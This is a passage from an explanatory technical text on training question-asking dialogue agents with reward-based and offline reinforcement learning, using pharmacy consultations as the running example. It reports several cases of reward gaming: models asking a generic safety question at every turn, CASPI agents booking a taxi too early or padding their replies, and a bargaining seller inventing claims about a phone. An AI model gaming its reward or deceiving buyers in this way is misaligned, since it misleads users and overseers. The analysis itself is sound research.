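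| Conversation so far | Facts still to come | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 35, cold for two days | Fever, temperature, type of cough | Ask |
| The same, plus fever | Temperature, type of cough | Ask |
| The same, plus 38.5 °C | Type of cough | Ask |
| The same, plus dry cough | None | Stop |

The idea is related to Hindsight Experience Replay, but the goal is a list of facts instead of a position that a robot reached. The model in training sees only the first column and writes either a question or a signal to stop. The decision score Rₛ is 1 if its choice to ask or stop matches the target, and 0 otherwise. A grader then gives the question a score Rₐ of 1 if it directly asks about any fact on the list, 0.5 if it is closely related to one, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The reward for the turn is

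R = Rₛ(1 + βRₐ) + Ω

The number β sets the weight of the question's quality. The format term Ω adds one point for a single question, half a point for two and nothing for more. It is also zero if the decision to ask or stop was wrong. Without this term, the model could ask several questions at once to raise the chance that one matches the list.

The next table shows scores for the opening turn, with β equal to 1 and no format term.

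| Output | Rₛ | Rₐ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a cough | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ask a relevant but vague question | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask about allergies | 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 1 or 1.5 |
| Stop | 0 | – | 0 |

A question about fever would also score 2, so the model loses nothing by starting with the cough. The allergy question can't earn full marks because this pharmacist never asked it. Its score depends on whether the grader considers allergies closely related to a list of cold symptoms.

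The separate scores in the experiments add up to the reported totals if β is 2 and a correct stop earns the full question score. The highest reward is then 4, which a well-formed question about the cough would earn.

The model is trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes five outputs for each turn, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the five outputs are a question about fever, a question about cough, a vague question, an allergy question that the grader calls irrelevant, and a stop. With β equal to 1 and no format term, their rewards are 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and their advantages are 0.94, 0.94, 0.27, −0.40 and −1.74. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The allergy question becomes less likely even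 though its reward is positive, because the other questions have higher rewards.

Each turn is a separate exercise that starts from the recorded conversation, so nobody has to answer these questions, and the algorithm never estimates their long-run value. Wei and colleagues say this protects the algorithm from extrapolation error, a common problem in offline reinforcement learning.

### Asked next or asked eventually

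If the grader gives 1 for a fact on the list and 0 for anything else, the average score over many logs for asking about a fact equals the share of similar conversations in which the expert went on to find it out. Learn-to-Ask therefore rewards a question according to how likely an expert is to ask it at any later point, whereas cloning learns how likely an expert is to ask it next.

The first column below is the 70/20/10 split used earlier, and the second is invented.

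| Question at the opening | Experts who ask it next | Experts who ask it eventually | Average reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 70% | 95% | 1.95 |
| Cough | 20% | 90% | 1.90 |
| Allergies | 10% | 30% | 1.30 |

The cough question now scores almost as well as the fever question as an opening, which corrects the main weakness of cloning. But the allergy question still scores badly if most experts leave it out, so the reward still reflects which questions experts tend to omit, even though it no longer reflects the order they tend to ask them in.

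The averages also recover some of the question order that the list ignores. In a single log, the model could get full marks for asking the colour of the client's phlegm before finding out whether he has any. Over many logs, this question scores lower than one about the type of cough, because pharmacists learn the colour only from clients who cough up phlegm.

The same reasoning explains a failure that Wei and colleagues had to prevent. The answers to pharmacists' standard safety questions can appear on most lists, so a model can score well by always asking about pregnancy. It could even ask at every turn of the same log, because its own earlier questions never appear in the recorded conversation.

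They solve this by leaving such generic facts off the lists. A developer can take a few hundred samples, count how often each fact appears and remove any that appears in more than a set share of them, such as 80 per cent. Reading the samples also works. This stops the model from exploiting the reward, but the facts it removes are largely safety checks. When a pharmacist does ask about allergies, the question then adds nothing to the target.

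Removing generic facts could also affect the decision to stop. If the pharmacist's last question was about allergies, removing the allergy leaves the list before that question empty, and under the rule, the model should stop. Wei and colleagues mention turns where the target is to continue although the list is empty, so their implementation may avoid some of these errors. The model would still get no credit for asking about allergies in particular.

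### Calibrating the prompts

Errors by the extractor or the grader become errors in the reward, so Wei and colleagues tune the prompts of both models automatically. In each round, a language model proposes variants of the best prompt so far by rewording it or adding and removing examples. The procedure tries each variant on a calibration set and keeps the one whose outputs agree best with a small set of answers checked by people. To save labour, people mainly check a handful of ambiguous cases.

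Agreement means that the extractor's lists match the human ones and that the grader's scores have a low mean squared error against human scores. Suppose people score three questions 1, 0.5 and 0. A prompt that leads the grader to scores of 1, 0 and 0 has an error of 0.08, and one that leads it to 1, 1 and 0.5 has an error of 0.17, so the procedure keeps the first prompt.

The procedure can also tune the prompt that tells the model being trained how to write its questions. This needs no human answers, because the procedure only searches for the prompt that produces the highest reward. Thirty rounds of tuning raised the average reward on 100 samples from 2.69 to 3.07, but the advantage almost disappeared after training. With the tuned prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model finished at 3.17 instead of 3.15, and the seven-billion-parameter model at 3.21 instead of 3.27. The experiment did not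 test the extractor and grader prompts, which matter more because they define the reward.

Calibration can show that a list matches the conversation and that the grader scores questions as a person would, but not that the pharmacist asked the right questions.

Developers also have to decide how strict the grader should be. AgentJet's *Learning to Ask*, a tutorial that reimplements the method, gives only 0.1 to a question so general that it would suit almost any symptom. With β equal to 1, the formula gives such a question 1.1, hardly more than it gives an irrelevant one.

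When a question covers relevant facts, this kind of grading can miss that a real client would struggle to answer it. The tutorial's example of a successful result has this problem. After training, the model asked a user with a midge bite, "Has itching or reddening appeared around this bite site recently without healing", and went on to mention frequent scratching. One of the suggested answers was "Yes indeed worse every evening".

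### Tests on the pharmacists' conversations

Wei and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,600 of the 2,000 pharmacist dialogues and kept the rest for testing. They compared the method with an untrained model, cloning, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The preferred answer was the pharmacist's, and the other was an irrelevant one written by a language model.

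In the table, a precise question is one that gets a full score from the grader. The share of precise questions covers turns where the model was right to continue, and the share of correct stops covers turns where the target was to stop.

| Training | Precise questions, 7B | Correct stops, 7B | Precise questions, 32B | Correct stops, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
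| Cloning | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Without the question score | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Without the stopping score | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Scores added, not multiplied | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Learn-to-Ask with CISPO | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

For the smaller model, precise questions rose from 0.13 to 0.41 and correct stops from 0.16 to 0.93. With 400 test conversations, these gains are far too large to be due to chance. For the larger model, most of the improvement over cloning was in the questions, because cloning had already taught it to stop correctly 87 per cent of the time.

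Preference training did especially badly on the larger model. Wei and colleagues argue that a model can't learn both what to ask and when to stop from a single preference. They also point out that the training signals can conflict if one expert asks about fever first and another about cough. Conflicting signals can't explain this result, because every rejected answer in the experiment was irrelevant. The comparisons may have been too easy for the model to learn the difference between a precise question and a vague one.

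The question score clearly contributes to the result, since removing it cut the share of precise questions by about half in both models. The test without the stopping score is less informative because the researchers removed every turn where the target was to stop and deleted the stopping instruction from the prompt, so the model had little chance of learning to stop.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them made little difference. Wei and colleagues say that multiplication was consistently slightly better, but the larger model's total reward was 3.19 with addition and 3.15 with multiplication. The training algorithm mattered more. Replacing GRPO with CISPO, a related algorithm, raised the larger model's share of precise questions from 0.37 to 0.49.

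Training made the smaller model better at stopping but slightly worse at continuing. When it should have continued, it did so 97.5 per cent of the time before training and 94.4 per cent after. If these errors are independent, the trained model would end a consultation that needs three questions too early about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the untrained model. The untrained model's figure overstates its skill, however, because a model that never stopped would score 100 per cent on this measure.

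Training did little harm to the models' other abilities. On nine public benchmarks, scores on medical tasks and instruction following stayed level or improved slightly, though the smaller model became somewhat worse at detecting medical hallucinations.

The offline measures are circular because they use the same kind of list and the same scoring rules as the reward. The test conversations are new, so the results show that the models learned something general about what these pharmacists find out, but not that the pharmacists found out the right things or that the extractor listed the right facts. If the training and test lists both leave out allergies, a model that asks about them loses marks in both training and testing. This may explain part of the clone's poor score, because cloning teaches the model to ask pharmacists' standard safety questions, which the grader may then mark as irrelevant.

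### Four weeks with real clients

Wei and colleagues also provide some evidence from a live service, an online medication assistant with thousands of users a day, where they deployed a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it on more than 100 times as much data as in the public experiment, covering ten times as many conditions. At this scale, the larger model did significantly better than the smaller one.

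For four weeks, the service sent a significant share of its users to the new model and a control group to the previous production model. The new model scored 93 per cent for the completeness of the information it gathered and 88 per cent for good questions. These scores are live versions of the offline measures for stopping and questioning, so they are partly circular in the same way.

The best-known result is that conversations with the new model led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in historical data from a parallel service staffed by people. The two services may have had different clients, prices or medicines, and the data come from different periods. The control group would have been a fairer comparison, but Wei and colleagues do not report its purchase rate. Even a fair comparison would measure sales, which may not match how much clients benefit.

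They regard the live results as strong evidence that the offline scores predict success in practice, but one deployed model cannot establish this. A proper test would deploy several models with different offline scores and check whether the higher-scoring ones served clients better.

It is also unclear whether the model outperformed human experts. The abstract of the 2025 version says it performed better than they did, but the conclusion calls its performance comparable. The ICML version reports improvements on multiple datasets and says the agent surpassed "an internal expert baseline under professional audit". Its lay summary describes that baseline as an existing expert system, which could mean software. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives the audit's size, criteria or scores.

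### When the model leaves the recorded path

In training, every turn starts from a conversation that a pharmacist conducted. In live use, the history contains the model's own questions, and an odd question early on can lead to replies unlike any in the logs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much this can matter. If εᵢ measures how far the model's choices differ from the experts' at turn i, counting from zero, H is the number of turns and Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward for a turn, then the expected returns differ by at most

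Rₘₐₓ · Σ (H − i)εᵢ

Early differences matter more because they affect every later turn. If the difference is 0.1 at each turn, the limit is 1.0 times Rₘₐₓ for a four-turn conversation and 3.6 times Rₘₐₓ for an eight-turn one. The problem should therefore be milder in short pharmacy consultations than in long counselling sessions. The formula describes the worst case and also includes harmless differences, such as asking about the cough first.

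A model could practise with a simulated client instead, but errors in the simulation add up in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that language models merely told to play a user often accept wrong answers or give away the solution. They got better results by first fine-tuning the simulator on what people said in recorded conversations. Expert logs contain clients' replies, so they could also be used to fine-tune a simulator. Learn-to-Ask avoids the simulator's errors, but the model never practises on its own conversations.

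### The questions experts leave out

Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert's later questions were close to the best possible plan. They describe the method as a practical simplification of inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes the expert aimed to cover the remaining facts and takes those facts from the log, rather than searching for a reward that explains the expert's choices.

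The assumption is most doubtful for questions that experts should ask but don't, and it can't be checked from the log, which doesn't contain the answers to those questions. Some training methods solve this by using cases in which all the facts are known. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play the doctor, using medical cases that include a complete set of patient facts and a correct answer. At each turn, the model proposes four questions. A second model answers all of them from the facts, and a third estimates how probable the correct answer is after each reply. Training favours the questions that raise this probability most, even though the conversation continues with only one of them.

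Across four test sets, the trained model chose the correct answer in an average of 63.1 per cent of cases, compared with 58.7 per cent for GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. It also asked roughly a third fewer questions. On one of the four sets, the two methods were nearly level, at 61.8 and 61.6 per cent.

Pharmacy logs contain neither a full set of facts nor a verified answer, so this approach needs additional data. Even then, a question about allergies might get little credit, because an allergy to aspirin doesn't make influenza more likely. The question would get credit if the correct answer were a safe medicine instead of a diagnosis.

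In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed details from 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial AI assistant, so they know exactly which facts are missing. A simulated user then reveals a fact only if a question matches it. The reward for a question is the number of facts it brings out, up to a limit, plus the average result of the conversations that could follow. Learn-to-Ask's reward includes neither part, so a question earns nothing extra for bringing out a second fact or for leading to a better conversation.

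After this training, a 27-billion-parameter model obtained missing information for more than 88 per cent of the vague requests, and it didn't ask too many questions when a request was complete. However, the list of facts still includes only what somebody mentioned. If the original request for a laptop recommendation didn't include a budget, the model earns no credit for new information by asking about it.

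### Information that nobody asked for

Learn-to-Ask also assumes that the facts a client supplied are the facts the expert wanted. The extraction prompt covers only information that the pharmacist elicited, but it can be hard to judge which facts those are. Suppose the client answers the question about his temperature with "38.5, and aspirin gives me a rash". If the extractor lists the rash, a question about aspirin gets full marks at the opening, even though there is no reason yet to ask about aspirin in particular. If the extractor leaves the rash out, the model gets no credit for asking about allergies, although the answer would have affected the choice of medicine.

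*Learning to be Proactive from Missed User-Signals in Multi-turn Dialogues* treats unrequested information as a possible sign of a missed opportunity. It looks for cases where users volunteer something and uses them to teach an agent to take the initiative. Looking for such cases in expert conversations could reveal gaps in the experts' questioning that Learn-to-Ask would reproduce. But clients also mention things that don't matter, so someone still has to decide which of the volunteered facts were worth asking for.

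The opposite error occurs when the expert asks for a fact and doesn't get it. If the client has no thermometer, his temperature may never appear on the list, and the pharmacist's sensible question scores nothing. This could be much more serious in counselling, where a client may avoid a question about self-harm. The extractor would then find no fact from the most important question of the conversation.

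The method suits the pharmacists' conversations because they consist mostly of short questions and direct answers. The format described by Wei and colleagues allows only asking a question or stopping, but counsellors also reassure and tutors also explain. Applying the method to counselling or tutoring would require a different kind of target, such as a change in what the student can do.

### Stopping where the pharmacist stopped

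The method assumes that the expert stopped asking questions at the right point. In the dataset from Alibaba Group, this is when the pharmacist would start looking up a medicine. The target is the same whether she stopped because she had enough information or because she was in a hurry.

This assumption is especially strong because the formula cancels the question score when the decision to ask or stop is wrong. With β equal to 1 and no format term, an allergy question at the start of the conversation earns 1 or 1.5. Once the client has described his cough, the target is to stop, and the same question earns 0. Stopping earns 2 if a correct stop gets the full question score. The model therefore learns not to ask about allergies just before a recommendation, when a careful pharmacist might well ask.

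Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the pharmacists' preference for short conversations, which tended to end within three to five turns. They suggest penalizing any conversation that ends without a critical safety question, even if the expert left it out. They also propose having a language model suggest further facts worth finding out and a reward model with broader medical knowledge score them. Another possibility is to learn from experts who overrule the model's questions in live use. The penalty would be the simplest to add, but someone would have to decide which questions are critical, because the logs don't include this.

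## Offline reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, and how it differs

The methods so far infer their reward. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a reward that someone wrote down, such as a penalty for leaving out a safety question, and every turn in the logs is already labeled with its reward. The algorithm treats these labels as correct, so its main difficulty is evaluating utterances that nobody in the logs tried.

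### The Bellman update

Most of these methods estimate Q(s, a), the value of utterance a in state s. In inverse reinforcement learning, this value assumes that the expert carries on in her usual manner. Q-learning assumes the best possible utterance at every later turn:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over everything the pharmacist could say next, and the average E over the client's possible replies. The algorithm starts with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly replaces the left side of the equation with the right, a step called the Bellman update. A log contains only one reply per turn, so the algorithm uses that reply in place of the average and relies on having many logs.

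The table shows the update applied to the pharmacist's log, with the hand-written reward, no discounting and all estimates starting at zero. For now, the maximum covers only the utterance she used.

| Turn | Reward | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about fever | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 17 |
| Ask for the temperature | −1 | −1 | −2 | 18 | 18 |
| Ask about a cough | −1 | −1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
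| Recommend; purchase | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each pass carries the reward from the sale back one turn. After four passes, each value equals the return from that turn, the same result as adding up the rewards. The update becomes useful when several logs contain the same state, because it carries back the value of the best recorded continuation, whichever log it came from.

### Why unrecorded utterances look too good

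In practice, the maximum covers every possible utterance, and almost none of them appear in the logs after that history. A neural network still estimates a value for each. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the maximum picks out the high ones, a problem called extrapolation error.

Suppose ten unrecorded utterances are equally good, and the network's estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 3 points too high. With a hundred utterances, it will be about 5 points too high. The Bellman update then passes this error back to the previous turn, where taking another maximum adds more error.

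Levine and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such mistakes by itself, because the system tries the overrated utterance, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An offline system can't try the utterance, so it doesn't get this correction. They describe an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the policy's real return first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. The fall resembles overfitting, but a larger dataset generally didn't prevent it.

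Language makes the problem worse because there are so many actions. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) trained chatbots that choose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. When trained with plain Q-learning and rewarded for asking questions, the bot asked almost nothing but questions, including "where did you say to me?", a phrase that doesn't occur in its data.

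### Staying close to the logs

One cure is to keep the new policy near the policy that produced the logs. The algorithm maximises the expected value minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and the best solution has a simple form:

π(a | s) ∝ π_log(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / α)

In the earlier sales example, the careful opening makes up only 10 per cent of conversations but succeeds 60 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the pushy one. If Q is the success rate and α is 1, the careful opening's share rises only to 13 per cent. With α at 0.1 it rises to 69 per cent, and at 0.05 to 98 per cent. An opening that nobody used stays at zero whatever its estimated value, so a wild overestimate can't lead the method to choose it.

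Levine and colleagues doubt that this divergence is the right measure of closeness. If the logged policy chose at random, the data would cover every action well, yet the constraint would force the new policy to stay fairly random too. They prefer to limit which actions the policy may use, but not how often it uses them. Because the staff used the careful opening 10 per cent of the time, the policy could then use it every time. But it is hard to establish which sentences the staff use at least sometimes, since most sentences occur once.

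Jaques and colleagues measure the policy's closeness to a pre-trained language model instead of to the logs. Their reward for each word includes the word's log-probability under that model, so a word that makes no sense in context lowers the policy's reward.

### Penalising the unfamiliar

The other cure leaves the policy alone and lowers the values. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, apply a method called conservative Q-learning to dialogue. Alongside the error in the Bellman equation, training minimises a multiple of

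log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded utterance)

where the sum runs over the possible utterances. Suppose the recorded question has a value of 18 and an unrecorded one has 21. The penalty is 3.05. If the unrecorded value falls to 15, the penalty almost disappears, at 0.05.

The expression equals the negative log-probability of the recorded utterance under a softmax policy, which is the loss that behaviour cloning minimises. Conservative Q-learning therefore fits values both to satisfy the Bellman equation and to make the expert's words likely.

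Jaques and colleagues use a different method to get similarly pessimistic value estimates. They estimate the value of the next state several times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and use the lowest estimate. Where the network has learned little from the data, the estimates vary widely and the lowest is very low.

Neither fix distinguishes a bad question from a good one that experts rarely ask. Both treat an allergy question that appears in 1 per cent of logs as risky, even though the danger here is in not asking it.

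### What given rewards have achieved in dialogue

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and replies. They computed rewards from the text, such as whether the user laughed or wrote something positive. New users then rated the bots on five seven-point scales. The ratings added up to 12.18 for the bot that stayed close to the language model and 8.70 for plain Q-learning, but the language model without any reinforcement learning scored 16.03. Although users rated them lower, the trained bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the language model, as they were trained to do. They also repeated themselves more.

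Verma and colleagues trained a system to bargain as a seller of second-hand goods. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, or −20 if the deal failed. At each turn, a language model proposed five replies, the system combined each with five prices, and a value network chose among the 25 candidates. Taking the maximum value over only these candidates kept implausible sentences out of consideration. Against five kinds of simulated buyer, the version with the conservative penalty closed 88.7 per cent of deals, compared with 32.9 per cent for the same language model without the value network.

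An older system that assembled its replies from stored sentences closed 80.4 per cent of its deals and earned about the same revenue as the reinforcement learning system, so most of the latter's advantage is over plain imitation. The three fixes that Verma and colleagues tried also earned nearly equal revenue, which suggests that restricting the system to plausible replies mattered more than which fix was used. They note that nothing in the reward makes the seller truthful. In one of their sample conversations, the seller assures a buyer that a phone comes with a charger and has been used for only a month, but neither claim is in the advertisement.

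Therapy has no sale price to use as a reward. Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022), in *SupervisorBot*, built a system that suggests topics to therapists, using transcripts of more than 950 sessions. Their reward is based on the Working Alliance Inventory, a 36-item questionnaire about the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on tasks and goals. The system computes the reward from how similar each turn's text is to the questionnaire items, not from patients' answers. Similarity is a doubtful substitute for an answer, because a patient who says he doesn't trust his therapist may use much the same words as an item about trust.

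The evaluation has a different problem because it measures imitation. Lin and colleagues report the correlation between the recommended topics and the ones therapists chose, which reached 0.3765 for their best system across all disorders. A system that chose better topics than the therapists did would score lower. Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf (2024), in *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer*, later obtained 0.361 with a combined alliance score, compared with 0.170 to 0.286 for older methods. The decision transformer had an advantage on this test because it predicts the recorded action from the history and the return, which is a form of imitation.

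### Weighting the words by the reward

Some offline methods use no value function. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the exact way to estimate a new policy's return from old conversations, which multiplies each conversation's reward by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio can become enormous because the ratios for individual turns multiply. If the new policy always uses an utterance that the old policy used 10 per cent of the time, the ratio for that turn is 10, and four such turns give 10,000.

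They replace u with 1 + log u, which is never larger. When the rewards aren't negative, the result is a lower bound on the return, and raising the bound amounts to maximising

reward of the conversation × Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is behaviour cloning with each turn weighted by the reward of its whole conversation. The bound is close only while the new policy resembles the old one. At a ratio of 2 the bound is 1.69, but at a ratio of 10 it is only 3.30. The method therefore gives little credit for departing from the old policy. With a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, the learned policy would use the careful opening 18 per cent of the time, the same as a clone of the successful logs.

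A variant subtracts the average reward for conversations with the same starting point, then divides by the standard deviation. Training on a conversation that turned out worse than average then makes the policy less likely to produce its words. In the sales example, this moves the policy steadily towards the careful opening. But the method needs several conversations from the same starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues generated three for each task, while a pharmacy's client has only one conversation.

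The variant had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments with exam questions, database queries and mathematics problems. In the simulated conversations, a user asked for a solution, then for deeper thought, then for a final answer. GPT-4o supplied the reward, and its scores did not always rise with accuracy. When the models reasoned before answering the database queries, GPT-4o gave the untrained model 5.65 out of 10 and the trained model 4.87, although the untrained model was right 20 per cent of the time and the trained model 65 per cent.

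### Learning turn rewards from a final score

A final score is much easier to obtain than a score for each turn. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2021) takes the final score as given and learns a reward for each turn from it. This method, CASPI, is between inverse reinforcement learning and offline learning with a fixed reward.

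The experiments used MultiWOZ, the collection of service dialogues on which Takanobu and colleagues trained their reward estimator. A formula scores each dialogue on three measures: whether the agent offered a suitable hotel or train, whether it supplied everything the user asked for, and how closely its wording matches the human agent's. The second measure is all-or-nothing, which makes the value of a turn depend on later turns, so one version uses the fraction of requests met instead.

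Comparisons are informative only if the dialogues differ in quality. Ramachandran and colleagues divide the data into ten parts and train ten small models to imitate the agents, each with one part held out. After every round of training, each model rewrites the agent's side of its held-out dialogues. The early rewrites are poor and the later ones are better, so the dialogues vary widely in quality.

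A network then gives every turn a reward between 0 and 1. For two dialogues with total rewards R₁ and R₂ and final scores M₁ and M₂, training minimises

−[M₁/(M₁ + M₂)] · log[R₁/(R₁ + R₂)] − [M₂/(M₁ + M₂)] · log[R₂/(R₁ + R₂)]

If the scores are 150 and 50, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal totals give a loss of 0.69, and totals of 3 and 1 give the minimum of 0.56. Totals of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same minimum, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the totals.

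A single pair doesn't determine how to divide a total among its turns. The division comes from scoring thousands of dialogues with the same network, which gives higher scores to kinds of turn that are common in good dialogues and rare in bad ones. In a train booking, the network gave 0.06 for asking which day, 0.13 for proposing a train, 0.23 for making the booking and 0.02 for saying goodbye. Cloning would count all four turns equally, and because goodbyes occur in almost every dialogue, much of a clone's training goes to them.

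CASPI weights the log-probability of each turn by these rewards. When Ramachandran and colleagues added it to MinTL, an existing dialogue system, the combined test score rose from 97.79 to 108.05. With a tenth of the data, MinTL plus CASPI completed more tasks than MinTL alone did with all of it.

The gain is partly circular because the test uses the same measures as the reward. Some agents exploited gaps in these measures, especially when trained on little data. One booked a taxi before it knew the destination or the departure time. Others gave long replies full of unrequested details, which kept their score for information from falling. With 5 per cent of the data, CASPI beat an older system trained on all of it on two of three automatic measures, but people found CASPI's replies less appropriate. Adding human judgements of 40 dialogues raised their appropriateness to a comparable level.

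The ambiguity of potential-based shaping does not affect the choices of a planner that adds up rewards, but it matters again when the reward is used as a weight. Suppose two replies in the same state have weights of 0.1 and 0.2, so the better one counts twice as much. Shaping could add 0.5 to both and subtract 0.5 from the turn before. The weights would then be 0.6 and 0.7, and the better reply would count only about 17% more.

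### Ranking more than two dialogues

*Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison from pairs of dialogues to larger groups. Its first loss, RewardNet, converts the final scores of N dialogues into shares that add up to one, does the same with their total predicted rewards, and trains the reward model to make the two sets of shares match. With two dialogues and no further transformation, RewardNet is the same as CASPI's loss.

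The other loss, RewardMLE, uses only the order. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the best dialogue wins against all the others, then the next best against those that remain. If three dialogues have total rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the probability of winning is proportional to the exponential of the total, the correct order has a probability of

0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The reverse order has a probability of 0.024. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed order more probable. A small error in a score has no effect unless it changes the order, which makes this loss attractive for noisy records such as client ratings.

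Feng and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so each reply is valued only by its own reward. They had found that learning a value function made training unstable. Besides weighting the recorded replies, they also have the policy generate its own replies, which they score with the learned reward, and they train the policy towards higher scores.

Their best version reached a combined score of 106.83, against 104.78 when they ran CASPI's published code. They report averages over repeated runs, while the 108.05 in the CASPI paper is a median. Comparing three dialogues instead of two accounts for 1.49 points of the gain, and training on the policy's own replies accounts for the other 0.56.

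They contrast their aim with that of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to justify the expert's behaviour. A reward that explains why one dialogue is better than another could also favour a dialogue better than any in the data. It would have to extrapolate to higher quality, because most of the ranked dialogues came from models that imitate people imperfectly.

A pharmacy would find it hard to repeat the procedure. A formula can score a rewritten restaurant booking, but nobody knows whether a client would have bought the medicine after a different conversation. The pharmacy could rank its real conversations by outcome instead. But those all come from trained pharmacists, so they differ less from one another, and much of the difference in outcome would come from the clients.

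### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Known beforehand | Must the data be expert? | Can it beat the expert? | What it extrapolates | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing beyond the logs | Yes | Only by avoiding occasional slips | Habits, to new histories | It repeats the experts' omissions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | How the expert's aims lead to choices | Yes, or nearly | Yes, if the inferred aim is right | The reward, to other utterances | The learned reward rises but quality doesn't |
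| Hindsight scoring (Learn-to-Ask) | Which facts count, and that experts stop at the right time | Yes | In the order and precision of questions | The grader's judgement | High scores despite missing questions |
| Hindsight regenerations | A score for each conversation | No | Yes, if the imagined clients are realistic | The client's replies | Gains in simulation that people don't confirm |
| Turn rewards from final scores | A score for each conversation | No, but quality must vary | Yes, by that score | The turn reward, to new replies | Greedy or long-winded agents |
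| Offline Q-learning | A reward for each turn | No, but good actions must occur | Yes, by that reward | The value of unrecorded utterances | Predicted values climb while real returns fall |

Whether a method needs expert data depends on where it gets its standard of quality. Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning take that standard from the expert's choices, so bad choices corrupt it. A method with a separate score can learn from bad conversations which utterances to avoid. It needs some of these failures in its data, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the successes with.

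Verma and colleagues write that imitation does not allow an agent to exceed human performance. That claim is a little too strong, since a clone that always makes the experts' most common choice can beat the average expert when the majority is right.

"Beating the expert" also means something different in each row. An offline learner that scores higher than the pharmacist has outperformed her on the designer's reward, which may differ from what she was trying to achieve.

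### Joining the good halves of two conversations

The clearest advantage of value learning is that it can combine parts of different logs, which is often called stitching. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers can probably make one with onions and carrots.

Suppose one pharmacy conversation starts well but ends badly, and another does the reverse. The state is the list of facts learned so far, and each question subtracts a point from the reward.

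| Conversation | Opening | Ending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three useful questions | Unsuitable medicine, no sale | −3 |
| B | Three vague questions that bring out nothing, then the three useful ones | Suitable medicine, sale worth 20 | 14 |
| Joined | Three useful questions | Suitable medicine, sale worth 20 | 17 |

Both conversations reach a state in which the pharmacist knows all three facts. The logs contain two recommendations from that state, worth 0 and 20, and the Bellman update keeps the 20. Working backward, it assigns values of 17, 18 and 19 to the three questions in conversation A, even though that conversation ended without a sale. A vague question at the start is worth 16 because it loses a point and leaves the conversation in its starting state. The best policy is to ask the three questions from conversation A and then make the recommendation from conversation B.

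Imitation can't select for that combination. A clone of both logs would sometimes produce it by chance, but its average return would be 5.5, the same as the average of the logs. A clone of the better log would get a return of 14 but would still ask vague questions. Reward-weighted fine-tuning has a similar problem because it gives A's efficient opening the same low weight as A's ending.

The example works only because the state is a short list. If the state is the full transcript, as in most recent work with language models, A and B never share a state after their first turn, and the only recommendation recorded after A's history is the unsuitable one. To combine the two halves, the network has to treat the two histories as alike and predict that B's medicine would have worked for A's client. The logs contain no such case, so the predicted value is an extrapolation, like those that caused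 the trouble earlier.

The judgement is sometimes sound. But suppose A's client had mentioned in passing that aspirin gives him a rash, and B's successful medicine was aspirin. A network that fails to account for the remark would join the two conversations and recommend aspirin to A's client despite his allergy. A strong penalty on unfamiliar actions would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful joins. How far a value learner improves on imitation in conversation therefore depends on how well its network recognises which differences between clients matter.

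### Extrapolation without a value function

As Wei and colleagues say, Learn-to-Ask is free of extrapolation error in a narrow sense, because it never uses one estimate to compute another, so errors can't build up from turn to turn. The same is true of Feng and colleagues' method, which uses a discount factor of zero.

Both methods still score utterances that no expert used. Training favours the model outputs that the grader or learned reward scores highest, which selects for overestimates, as the maximum in the Bellman update does. If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score among five equally good questions will be about 0.23 too high on average. Over many rounds, the model learns to write the kinds of questions that the grader overrates.

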